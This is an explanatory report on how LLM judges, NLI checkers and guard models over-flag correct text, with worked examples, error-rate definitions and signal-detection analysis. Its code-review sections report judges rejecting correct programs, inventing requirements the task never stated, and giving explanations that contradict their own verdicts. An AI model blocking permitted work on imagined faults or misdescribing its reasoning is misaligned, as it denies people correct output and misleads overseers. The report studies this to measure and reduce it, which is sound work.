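# Over-flagging by LLM and NLI judges: measuring false positives and calibrating a judge before its flags block anything

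## What a judge model does and what counts as a false positive

In work on large language models (LLMs), a judge is a model that reads text written by another model, the generator, and returns a verdict such as correct or wrong, supported or unsupported, safe or unsafe. Developers use judges to score models in tests and to check text in running products. An adverse verdict is called a flag, and in a product it may hold the text back, send it to a person or return it to the generator for another try. A judge over-flags when it flags text that has nothing wrong with it. Many judges make the opposite error and miss real faults, and some make both errors.

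Organisations use models as judges because generators write far faster than people can read. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations adopting automated overseers out of necessity for code review, content moderation, compliance checks and answers drawn from retrieved documents. Ordinary software can do some of this work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, rates code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Human graders can handle such answers, but they are slow and expensive. Model-based graders can handle free text at scale, but their verdicts may change from run to run and they need checking against human graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European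 Union, similarly asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Three kinds of judge

The most flexible judge is a general-purpose LLM with a prompt, because the prompt can include any question that someone can write down. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes this kind of judge as a powerful LLM plus judging instructions. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave LLM reviewers a specification and one hardware module in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. He instructed them to judge the module without repairing it, and to return a verdict (correct, buggy or abstain), a confidence and a short reason.

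A natural language inference (NLI) model is a narrower tool. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To use it as a judge, a developer supplies the evidence as the premise and the generator's claim as the hypothesis. The method in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into single claims and pairs each with the most similar passage of the evidence. When a product needs a yes-or-no verdict, developers may merge "contradicted" and "left open" into one class, "not supported", an option that *CLATTER* (2025) mentions in a footnote. A claim that the evidence doesn't address then gets the same verdict as a claim that the evidence refutes.

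Guard models are judges trained to sort requests and responses into safe and unsafe, usually with power to block. Some use a fixed list of harms, and others read a policy from the prompt. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents Qwen3Guard, which has a middle class, "controversial", that the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that returns fourteen scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, instead of a verdict. The operator picks the threshold above which a score becomes a flag.

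### A correct balance and a wrong flag

In an invented example used throughout, a customer asks a company's billing assistant what she owes. The assistant looks up her account, the database returns the amount and due date, and the assistant writes, "Your balance is $142.10, due 14 March." A judge model checks the reply before it is sent. The only reference material in the judge's prompt is the company's policy handbook, which covers late fees and payment plans but doesn't list customers' balances. The judge flags the figure as fabricated, and the company's software withholds the reply.

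The figure matches the recorded output of a tool, so the sentence is a tool-verified statement. The flag is a false positive even though the handbook does not support the figure, because the company wanted to know whether the assistant had made the number up, and it had not. An NLI model with the handbook as premise would probably produce the same flag, because it would label the figure "left open", which counts as "not supported". A guard model might flag the sentence for a different reason. Qwen3Guard's policy, for example, lists unauthorised disclosure of financial details as a harm, so a model that failed to account for who was asking could flag the balance as a leak.

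So whether a flag is false depends on the question and on the record used to answer it, and published scores depend on both too. On the safety benchmark Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score (a blend of catch rate and precision, both defined below) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks define "unsafe" differently, so a flag on a borderline request can be correct on Aegis but a false positive on OpenAI's benchmark.

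Labels can also be wrong. The error analysis of another guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the model's verdict looked more defensible than the benchmark's in a notable portion of the apparent false positives. Label errors had a much larger effect in code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five LLMs whether short programs met their written requirements and reported that the models often rejected correct ones, most of all when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models. Under that same prompt and the original scoring, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Farrag then audited the labels, found among other problems that the released code never ran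 one benchmark's tests, and revised the 20.3% to 5.9%. Label errors therefore accounted for well over half of the newer models' apparent over-flagging.

### The table of verdicts

Suppose the company pulls 100 of the assistant's messages, staff compare each with the account records, and ten turn out to contain a real error. The judge has read the same 100. With a flag as the positive result, its verdicts fall into four cells (the counts are invented too):

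| | Message has a real violation | Message is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 8 (catches) | 18 (false positives) | 26 |
| Judge passes | 2 (misses) | 72 (correct passes) | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Every rate that matters comes from these cells:

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of correct items that the judge flags | 18 / 90 = 20% |
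| Catch rate | Share of real violations that the judge flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of real violations that the judge passes | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 8 / 26 = 31% |
| Base rate | Share of all items that are real violations | 10 / 100 = 10% |

Most of the confusion comes from the choice of denominator. Someone who says that "20% are false positives" has divided the 18 false flags by the 90 correct messages. Dividing by all 100 messages gives 18%. Dividing by the 26 flags gives 69%, which is the share of false flags a support team will see when working through them. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can fall sharply when errors become rare, even though the judge has not changed.

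Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for these rates. The judge above gets 80 of 100 right, but a judge that never flagged anything would get 90. A single score can also hide large differences between judges. In Mahmud's results, eleven of the twelve LLM reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while the false-positive rate ran from 2% to 59%. Testing only on buggy modules would have made those eleven look nearly interchangeable.

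### Papers that count the other way round

Many papers treat "correct" as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". Jin and Chen label a correct program 1 and a buggy one 0, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects, and their "false positive" is a buggy program that it accepts. When they warn of a high false-negative rate, they mean over-flagging.

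*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also treats a correct answer as the positive case. It defines "sensitivity" as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and "specificity" as the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In the paper's example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 therefore catches 70% of incorrect answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. A reader used to medical tests would think that it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Chen and colleagues explicitly use "sensitivity" for a third quantity, the d' discussed in the next paragraphs.

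Mahmud and Farrag both use the neutral terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which avoid this confusion. In this report, a false rejection is a false positive and a false acceptance is a miss. From here on, a flag counts as the positive result in every figure, whatever the source called it.

### Flagging more without telling better

A judge can have a high false-positive rate because good and bad text look alike to it, or because it needs very little sign of a problem before it flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human perception, gives each cause its own number. The theory supposes that every text produces some amount of evidence that something is wrong. For correct texts these amounts form one bell curve, for texts with violations they form another, further up the scale, and the judge flags whatever lies above a certain line. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*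 (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here read:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false-positive rate)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first number, d', is the distance between the two curves, which measures how well the judge tells bad text from good. The second, c, is the decision criterion, the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. The judge is quick to flag when c is negative and slow to flag when it is positive. For the invented billing judge, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d' is 1.68 and c is 0. Most of its flags are still wrong, even with the line at the midpoint, because correct messages outnumber bad ones nine to one.

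Chen and colleagues supply a real pair of measurements. Five LLMs judged restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks, each recommendation either correct or in breach of exactly one of the customer's criteria. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the trace, an account of the steps that the recommending assistant claims to have taken. These are the pooled results for the version in which the review excerpts did not say which restaurant they described:

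| | Catch rate | False-positive rate | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 | 80% |
| Detailed trace | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 | 70% |

With the detailed trace, the judges flagged 21 percentage points more of the correct work. The criterion moved a long way towards flagging, while d' rose only slightly. Even that small rise means little, because the catch rate was already near 100%, where a few extra catches change d' noticeably. At exactly 100% the formula gives infinity, so the researchers applied a standard correction, and the table's rounded rates will not reproduce their values. The judges had not become worse at telling good work from bad, though accuracy alone would suggest they had, because it fell by ten points. Chen and colleagues conclude that poor discrimination calls for a more capable model, while a displaced criterion calls for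 changing how much evidence the judge requires.

Two of Mahmud's reviewers show the reverse situation, with similar false-positive rates but different causes. Gemma 4 31B rejected 38.6% of correct modules and caught 96.5% of the bugs, while Llama 3.3 70B rejected 41.2% and caught 73.7%. The formulas give Gemma a d' of 2.10 and a c of −0.76, and Llama a d' of 0.86 and a c of −0.21. If Gemma's line could move to the midpoint, its false-positive rate would drop to about 15% and its catch rate to about 85%. The same move would leave Llama wrongly flagging a third of correct modules and catching only two thirds of the bugs.

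The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and a prompted judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. Even with scores, adjusting the threshold may not help. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, on their own benchmark of harmful and safe requests. At default settings, the two had nearly the same F1. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Scores from reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to remove the false positives also removes many correct flags.

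The sign of c, like the error rates, depends on which outcome counts as positive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which studies judges that read images as well as text, counts accepting an answer as a hit. Its d' agrees with the one above, but its c has the opposite sign, so a positive value means the judge is inclined to reject.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

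The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration in two steps: establish how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, then use that relation to get a result from a new reading. For a judge, the known values are the correct verdicts people have already settled on for a set of items. The team runs the judge on those items, works out its false-positive rate and catch rate, and uses both to interpret later flags. This report uses "calibration" in that sense, as do Lee and colleagues in the term "calibration dataset". Rewriting the prompt or moving the threshold afterwards is separate from calibration, and the judge then needs measuring again.

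Machine-learning papers often use "calibration" differently, to mean that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses the word this way and describes LLM judges as systematically overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in 14 models, using expected calibration error, which averages that gap, and four related metrics.

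A judge can have well-calibrated confidence and still be unfit to block anything. If its confidence is 60% for every flag and 60% of its flags are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but four flags in ten are wrong. Calibrated confidence would at least let a team set doubtful flags aside for a person to read, but some judges lack even that. The mean confidence of Qwen3-next-80b, the most flag-prone of the five judges Chen and colleagues tested, was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

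## How NLI checkers flag supported text

The judge flagged the billing assistant's correct balance because it was checking against the wrong document. NLI checkers also flag statements that the right document supports. Most of them work in five steps. The software splits an answer into sentences or single claims and pairs each one with passages from the source. For each pair, the NLI model gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral (the passage leaves the claim open). The software then combines the probabilities into a score and compares it with a threshold. An error at any of these steps can cause a supported statement to be flagged.

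Suppose a customer asks the billing assistant what two late payments in the same year would cost. This time the handbook is the right source, and it has three passages on the subject:

- Passage A: "A payment that arrives after its due date incurs a $15 late fee."
- Passage B: "A second late payment within twelve months incurs a $25 fee instead."
- Passage C: "Customers may request a payment plan at any time."

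The assistant replies, "The first late payment costs $15. The second costs $25. Together that makes $40." All three sentences are right. An NLI model might return the following invented probabilities, in the order entailment / neutral / contradiction:

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The first late payment costs $15." | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 |
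| "The second costs $25." | 0.03 / 0.37 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 |
| "Together that makes $40." | 0.02 / 0.68 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 |

A passage clearly supports each of the first two sentences. No passage clearly supports the third, because the figure $40 appears nowhere in the handbook and no single passage contains both fees. Passage A also seems to contradict the second sentence, because that sentence doesn't say what "the second" refers to.

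### Where the sentence-pair method came from

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI used the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and they worked poorly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to a mismatch in length, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. In the paper's example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a summary whose last sentence had no support.

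SummaC addresses this by comparing every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. The simpler version keeps only the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, then averages these values across the summary's sentences. In the illustration, the values were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a score of 0.67. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the probabilities for a sentence. Across six datasets of summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of correct ones passed) of 74.4%, five points above the best earlier method.

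The simpler version scores the billing answer's three sentences 0.94, 0.81 and 0.02, an average of 0.59. So the correct answer scores lower than the faulty summary, and any threshold that flags the summary will also flag the answer. In both texts one sentence pulls the average down, and you can't tell from the score whether that sentence is fabricated or states a sum.

*TRUE* (2022) extended the testing to dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases, using 12 methods and 11 datasets. To make the datasets comparable, it labeled a text "inconsistent" if the source either refuted it or left it open, even if the text was true. That rule suits summaries, which should add nothing to the source, better than it suits an assistant's answers, which may properly draw on general knowledge.

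An NLI model with 11 billion parameters that read each source whole did about as well in these tests as SummaC's sentence pairs. A larger model can therefore make up for some of the mismatch in length, though all of the three best methods did worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers also read 80 examples that all three methods got wrong and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. A checker's apparent false positives will probably include a similar concentration of bad labels.

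### Splitting: pronouns, fragments and small talk

Splitting a text removes context, which most obviously causes trouble with pronouns. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example in which the premise was "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim was the same sentence with "it" replaced by "The programming language Plankalkül". The NLI model labelled the claim neutral because the name was in the preceding sentence, outside the premise.

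A checker can also report a contradiction when a pronoun is separated from the name it stands for. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents a checker called HallDetect and describes such pronouns as HallDetect's main bottleneck. The invented score of 0.60 for "The second costs $25" is an error of this kind.

But unclear pronouns don't always lead to flags. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), an NLI judge gave a 0.9995 score to a definition whose subject appeared in the source sentence only as an unresolved pronoun. Such pairs made up 5% of the items the judge should have rejected and 43% of those it wrongly accepted.

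In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested detectors small enough to run on a laptop. On question answering, the correct answers that their NLI detector flagged were just a name or a number, such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two". They suggest that such short answers contain too little material to confirm entailment. The same detector missed fluent fabrications written in full sentences.

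Checkers can flag sentences that make no factual claim for a source to support. In *TRUE*, the best methods wrongly flagged personal remarks in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses examined. One of these responses, checked against an encyclopedia text on stamp collecting, began with the speaker saying they had never heard of stamps. A checker could flag a support assistant's opening "I'm sorry about the confusion" for the same reason.

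### Pairing: missing passages and divided support

A checker may flag a supported sentence because the model never received the passage that supports it. If the checker read only passage A of the handbook, the highest entailment score for "The second costs $25" would fall from 0.81 to 0.03, and the average for the answer would fall from 0.59 to 0.33.

Faujdar and Kadvani measured how much this matters. They used HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct texts with wrong ones that ChatGPT wrote to order, and tested 2,000 texts for each of three tasks. Their NLI detector read the first 800 characters of the source and scored each text as 1 minus the probability of entailment, so neutral counted against the text as much as contradiction did. They chose the thresholds on separate data. The false-positive rates below follow by arithmetic from the accuracy, precision and F1 in the paper:

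| Task and method | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 63% | 9% |
| Dialogue | 78% | 50% |
| Summaries, one pass over 800 characters | 71% | 60% |
| Summaries, whole source in chunks, averaged | 62% | 35% |

On summaries, the single-pass detector was barely better than guessing. Its limit was 800 characters, and half of the source documents were longer than 3,458, so it typically missed about three quarters of the text. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters helped, but raising it to 3,200 made the results worse because the premise then typically exceeded the model's configured maximum of 512 tokens.

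The best results came from a method like SummaC's, which split the source into chunks and compared each with every sentence of the summary. It needed about twenty times as many NLI calls and still flagged roughly a third of the correct summaries. Truncation therefore explains much but not all of the over-flagging on this task. These rates come from one benchmark of artificial errors and could be quite different on a product's own texts.

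A checker that looks at one passage at a time will miss support that is split across two passages, even if it has the whole source. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem for summary sentences that combine two source sentences. They tried using blocks of two neighbouring sentences as premises, but balanced accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Larger blocks bring back the original problem with long premises, and blocks of neighbouring sentences don't help when the two facts are pages apart.

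A more capable model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* reports that an NLI model often struggled with claims that drew on several parts of the context, so an LLM was used instead. The researchers checked 80 of the LLM's verdicts by hand and disagreed with five. In two of those five, the LLM had rejected a supported claim that combined information from several places.

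### Labelling: inferences and paraphrases

The model can also have the right passage in front of it and choose the wrong label. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained an NLI model with about a billion parameters to judge sentences while a generator is still writing them. They then took 30 supported texts that the model had flagged and sorted them by the main cause of the error:

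| Cause of the wrong flag | Texts out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support required an inference, for example about time or cause | 13 |
| Plain mistake on clear text | 6 |
| Paraphrase with few words in common with the source | 4 |
| Unfinished sentence with too little content to judge | 4 |
| Wrong human label | 2 |
| Support required outside knowledge | 1 |

They also sorted 30 unsupported texts that the model had passed. Ten of these shared many words or structures with the source, which may have led the model to predict entailment. Relying on word overlap thus seems to make the model accept unsupported statements that reuse the source's words and flag supported ones that are worded differently. The counts cover only 30 examples of each error from a single model, so they show which kinds of error occur but only roughly how common each is.

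"Together that makes $40" belongs with the 13 inferences. Neutral is arguably the correct label for each of its pairs, because neither fee passage alone entails the total. The error occurs when the developer's rule treats neutral as a violation.

### Combining the scores

The rule for combining probabilities can decide the verdict by itself. Here are four plausible rules, applied to the table of probabilities for the late-fee answer:

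| The checker flags the answer if... | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the average of the sentences' best entailment values is below 0.5 | 0.59 | Pass |
| any sentence's best entailment value is below 0.5 | 0.02 | Flag, because of the third sentence |
| any sentence's highest contradiction exceeds its best entailment | 0.30 against 0.02 | Flag, because of the third sentence |
| any pair has a contradiction value above 0.5 | 0.60 | Flag, because of the second sentence |

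*HalluScan* averages scores across claims, comparing each claim with only the most similar passage. Averaging is lenient, so an answer can pass with one fabricated sentence among several good ones. The other three rules catch that sentence, but they also flag the whole answer when a single label is wrong, so they flag long answers more often than short ones.

HallDetect follows a version of the third rule. It splits the source into as many as 31 overlapping chunks and takes each claim's highest entailment and contradiction scores across all chunks. It flags the response if any claim's contradiction score equals or exceeds its entailment score. Each additional chunk therefore increases the chance of a spurious contradiction.

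HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of faulty news summaries, depending on which LLM extracted the claims, and 58% to 64% of its flags were right. If about half of the summaries were faulty, as in *TRUE*'s version of this dataset, it must have flagged more than half of the correct ones. On dialogue summaries, only about 21% of its flags were right. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this balance for audits in which a missed error is worse than a false alarm, but the same settings would be a poor choice for a checker that blocks replies.

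The last step is setting the threshold, and a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all false answers can also flag every correct one. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds so that each method would catch about 95% of HaluEval's false answers. At that setting, a score from one NLI model flagged 100% of the correct answers, and a combination of two NLI models flagged 57%. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged only 7%, but it caught only 67% of the false answers, so its false-positive rate is not directly comparable with the others. Faujdar and Kadvani's 9% false-positive rate on question answering comes from the same benchmark, but with a different NLI model and a threshold that caught 63% of the false answers. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without the catch rate, and choosing the threshold is part of correcting a judge.

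Some of the highest published false-positive rates come from software projects' own pages. Director-AI's *Benchmarks*, the results page of a tool for checking LLM output, reports that an early version rejected 95% of 200 correct HaluEval summaries. Changing the aggregation rule cut this to 60%, and several further changes cut it to 10.5%. The page gives no catch rates for these steps, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging fewer summaries overall, whether correct or not.

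The page also gives conflicting false-positive rates for 150 correct answers about company filings. One table lists 96.7% at a threshold of 0.30, and another lists 0% at thresholds up to 0.30. The page mentions a change in how the tool scales its scores, which might explain the difference. Faujdar and Kadvani's 60% on summaries makes very high rates believable, but Director-AI's figures still need to be checked by rerunning the scripts it lists on correct and faulty texts together.

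### Labels that nobody has checked

Readers can mistake a count of NLI labels for a count of errors. Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, put 100 questions about disease outbreaks in Bangladesh to four LLMs. An NLI model then compared 400 sentences, one for each answer, with reference passages from World Health Organization reports and journal articles. It labelled 246 of them neutral (61.5%), 131 contradictions (32.8%) and 23 entailed (5.8%). Hasan attributes the neutral labels to the LLMs' hedged style and treats the contradictions as direct evidence of factual errors.

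A product using this checker would flag 377 of the 400 sentences, or 94%, if it treated neutral labels as well as contradictions as violations. If it counted only contradictions, it would flag 131, or 33%. No person labelled the flagged sentences, so the counts don't show how many of those flags would be false. They are consistent with a perfect checker that found 131 real errors, but also with 400 correct sentences and a false-positive rate of 33%. A neutral label could mean a fabrication, a true detail that the passage omits or a conclusion that the model failed to draw.

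One result suggests that the checker accounts for much of the pattern. It labeled none of GPT-4's 100 sentences as entailed, although LLMs had written the questions from the reference passages. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 never gave an answer that the passage supported. The study's second measure, scores from LLM judges, can't be used to test this explanation because the reported scores are synthetic stand-ins for a missing data file.

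NLI scores don't always agree with human ratings. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of LLM-written summaries of clinical trials, found almost no correlation (−0.058) between entailment scores and a human rating of unsupported claims. The result comes from 51 summaries and one annotator, so it is weak evidence about NLI in general. It is still a good reason to have people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged sentences before anyone reports the label counts as an error rate.

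### NLI as a second filter

NLI can also remove another model's flags. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, does this in a system called HaluGate. A first model decides whether the user's request calls for facts, so that requests for poems and code skip the check. According to *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), 40% to 60% of requests skip it. A second model compares the answer with tool output or retrieved documents and marks each unsupported token, and the software joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans.

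Only these spans go to the NLI model. If it returns entailment, HaluGate drops the flag as a false positive. If it returns contradiction, HaluGate reports an error. If it returns neutral, HaluGate keeps the flag at a lower severity and describes the span as "unverifiable". The complete check takes 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases.

vLLM explains the second filter by the weakness of the first detector. Alone, the token detector has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the unsupported content, and a third of its flags are false, or one false flag for every two correct ones. The NLI model can reduce the false flags, but it cannot recover anything that the detector missed, and every correct flag that it drops lowers the catch rate further. vLLM publishes no false-positive rate or catch rate for the two models together, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

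The filter also has the weaknesses of any NLI checker. Its hypotheses are fragments such as "built in 1950", which resemble the short answers that Faujdar and Kadvani's detector wrongly flagged. If the token detector marked "$40" in the late-fee answer, the NLI model would probably return neutral, and the flag would remain. The operator can have HaluGate log the flag, attach a warning to the reply or block the reply. vLLM's sample configuration attaches a warning, and vLLM suggests blocking only for high-severity contradictions. With either approach, the customer would still receive the correct total.

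## How LLM judges find faults that are not there, and when they accept too much

An LLM judge can avoid some of the errors that NLI checkers make. It can read the whole handbook at once, add $15 and $25, and accept that two late payments cost $40. But it can also raise its own objection, such as that the reply should have mentioned payment plans, and flag the reply for it. The most detailed evidence about such objections comes from code review, where running the program can often show whether an objection is right.

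### Correct programs that judges rejected

Jin and Chen took 737 programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval (164 tasks), MBPP (533) and QuixBugs (40). Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five LLMs read the programs one at a time, without running them, and answered whether each met its requirement. The shortest of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

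The table gives the results on HumanEval, with the names Jin and Chen use for the two errors swapped as before. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
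| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the shortest prompt it accepted 4 of the 164 buggy programs and rejected 43 of the correct ones. With the full prompt it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, an increase of 77 false positives.

All five models rejected more correct programs under the full prompt than under the shortest one, on all three benchmarks. The request for an explanation by itself made GPT-4o and Llama much more likely to reject correct programs, but Mistral rejected fewer of them on every benchmark.

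The formulas for d' and c show that the full prompt mostly moved the decision criterion. On HumanEval, c went from −0.67 to −1.07 for Claude, from −0.36 to −0.59 for Gemini, from −0.57 to −0.81 for Mistral and from −0.57 to −1.27 for Llama. All four moved towards flagging. Their d' changed by 0.26 at most, rising for Claude and falling for the other three. (GPT-4o is left out because it missed nothing under the full prompt.)

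The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result. Another table in the same paper shows Claude rejecting 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs under the full prompt, while the first table shows 36.0%. MBPP is the weakest of the three benchmarks. Farrag found that its 533 tasks contain only 91 different requirements, and that eight of its "correct" programs fail stronger tests and appear 46 times in total.

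### What the judges objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason given. Four categories covered 87% of them. They define the categories without an example of each, so the examples below are invented. Suppose the requirement is "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list", and a correct program goes through every position in the list and adds each number that is divisible by two.

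| Category | Share | What the judge does | Invented objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Calls the algorithm wrong, often without a case that would show it | "The running total is not updated properly, so the result will be wrong." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Imposes a condition that the requirement does not contain | "The function fails to reject negative numbers." |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Reports an off-by-one mistake that isn't there | "The loop stops one short and skips the last number." |
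| Misread specification | 11.7% | Misunderstands what the requirement asks for | "The function should add the numbers at even positions." |

The remaining explanations included imagined crashes, assumptions about input types and complaints about speed or style. Complaints about speed and style were rare, so telling the judge to ignore them would probably remove few false positives. Nearly half of the objections were general claims of faulty logic, which are the hardest to check because they often don't name an input that fails.

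LLMs rejected correct Verilog hardware modules for similar reasons. Mahmud read the rejections and found that the models had misapplied language rules, flagged legal constructs from a newer dialect, and invented requirements about timing or coding conventions.

Some explanations contradicted their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare explanations with verdicts, without judging the code. GPT-4o's own reviews included 61 contradictions, and in 93% of these it had rejected a program while arguing that the program was right. Gemini's reviews included 147, and in 88% of these it had accepted a program while describing a fault. Judged by their verdicts alone, the two models have opposite habits, but both often gave explanations that supported the other verdict.

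An objection to a "correct" program is sometimes right. Farrag examined 135 such programs that at least one newer model had rejected under the full prompt. Earlier checks had already found defects in 38 of them, and Farrag found another 39 defective programs, many with faults that appear only on unusual inputs such as very large integers. For 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had named the real defect.

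An LLM judge did worse in a check on mathematics. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, sampled 50 flags that the model Ministral-3-14B had raised on solutions that people had verified as correct. One author read the flags and judged 41 wrong, 8 defensible on a stricter reading and 1 probably right. In one of the wrong flags, the model labelled the multiplication correct but marked the "unit isolation" as a fault. The two checks used different tasks, models and labels, so neither gives a general rate of false objections.

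### Why asking for a repair might add flags

Jin and Chen's data show that the full prompt moved the criterion, but not why. Their prompt asks for the yes or no before the explanation and the fix. Unless a model reasons before it answers, its explanation can't have influenced its verdict, so the effect must come from the request for an explanation and a fix.

How the request affects the model is conjecture. Jin and Chen suggest that an explicit goal of repair may bias a model towards finding something to repair. They also acknowledge that the longer prompt may imply a stricter standard, such as good engineering practice. If so, some of the judge's "errors" would be correct answers to a different question. Farrag mentions another possibility, that models tend to go along with the premise of a request. The full prompt fits this idea, since two of its three steps apply only if the answer is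 no.

An experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri provides some support. They told a model that it would have to repair a solution right after checking it, either in every case or only if it reported an error. Qwen3.6-27B flagged correct solutions about three percentage points more often when the repair depended on its reporting an error, and this held for all five wordings of the task. A model that avoided work would have flagged them less often. But the effects of announcing a future repair differed between model families, so this is evidence about one model.

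Explanations don't have to cause over-flagging. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first and the reason second, so the models mostly used the reason to justify a verdict they had already given. He tried reversing the order and adding an instruction to trace the circuit's signals step by step. For three models that had over-flagged, the two changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected fewer correct modules. Reversing the order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average, since a reason given before the verdict can still change it. The tracing instruction alone, with the verdict still first, tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point.

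### Newer judges flag less, but the pattern remains

Jin and Chen tested models that are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than a year old. Farrag's six newer models, mostly small and fast ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rejected far fewer correct programs. With the corrected labels, their false-positive rate was 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 5.9% under the full prompt. They accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of the buggy programs, respectively. These false-positive rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

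The increase was therefore much smaller in percentage points than in the original study, but in both, the full prompt produced roughly one and a half times as many false positives. The models also differed widely. Before the last round of label corrections, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs under the full prompt and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%.

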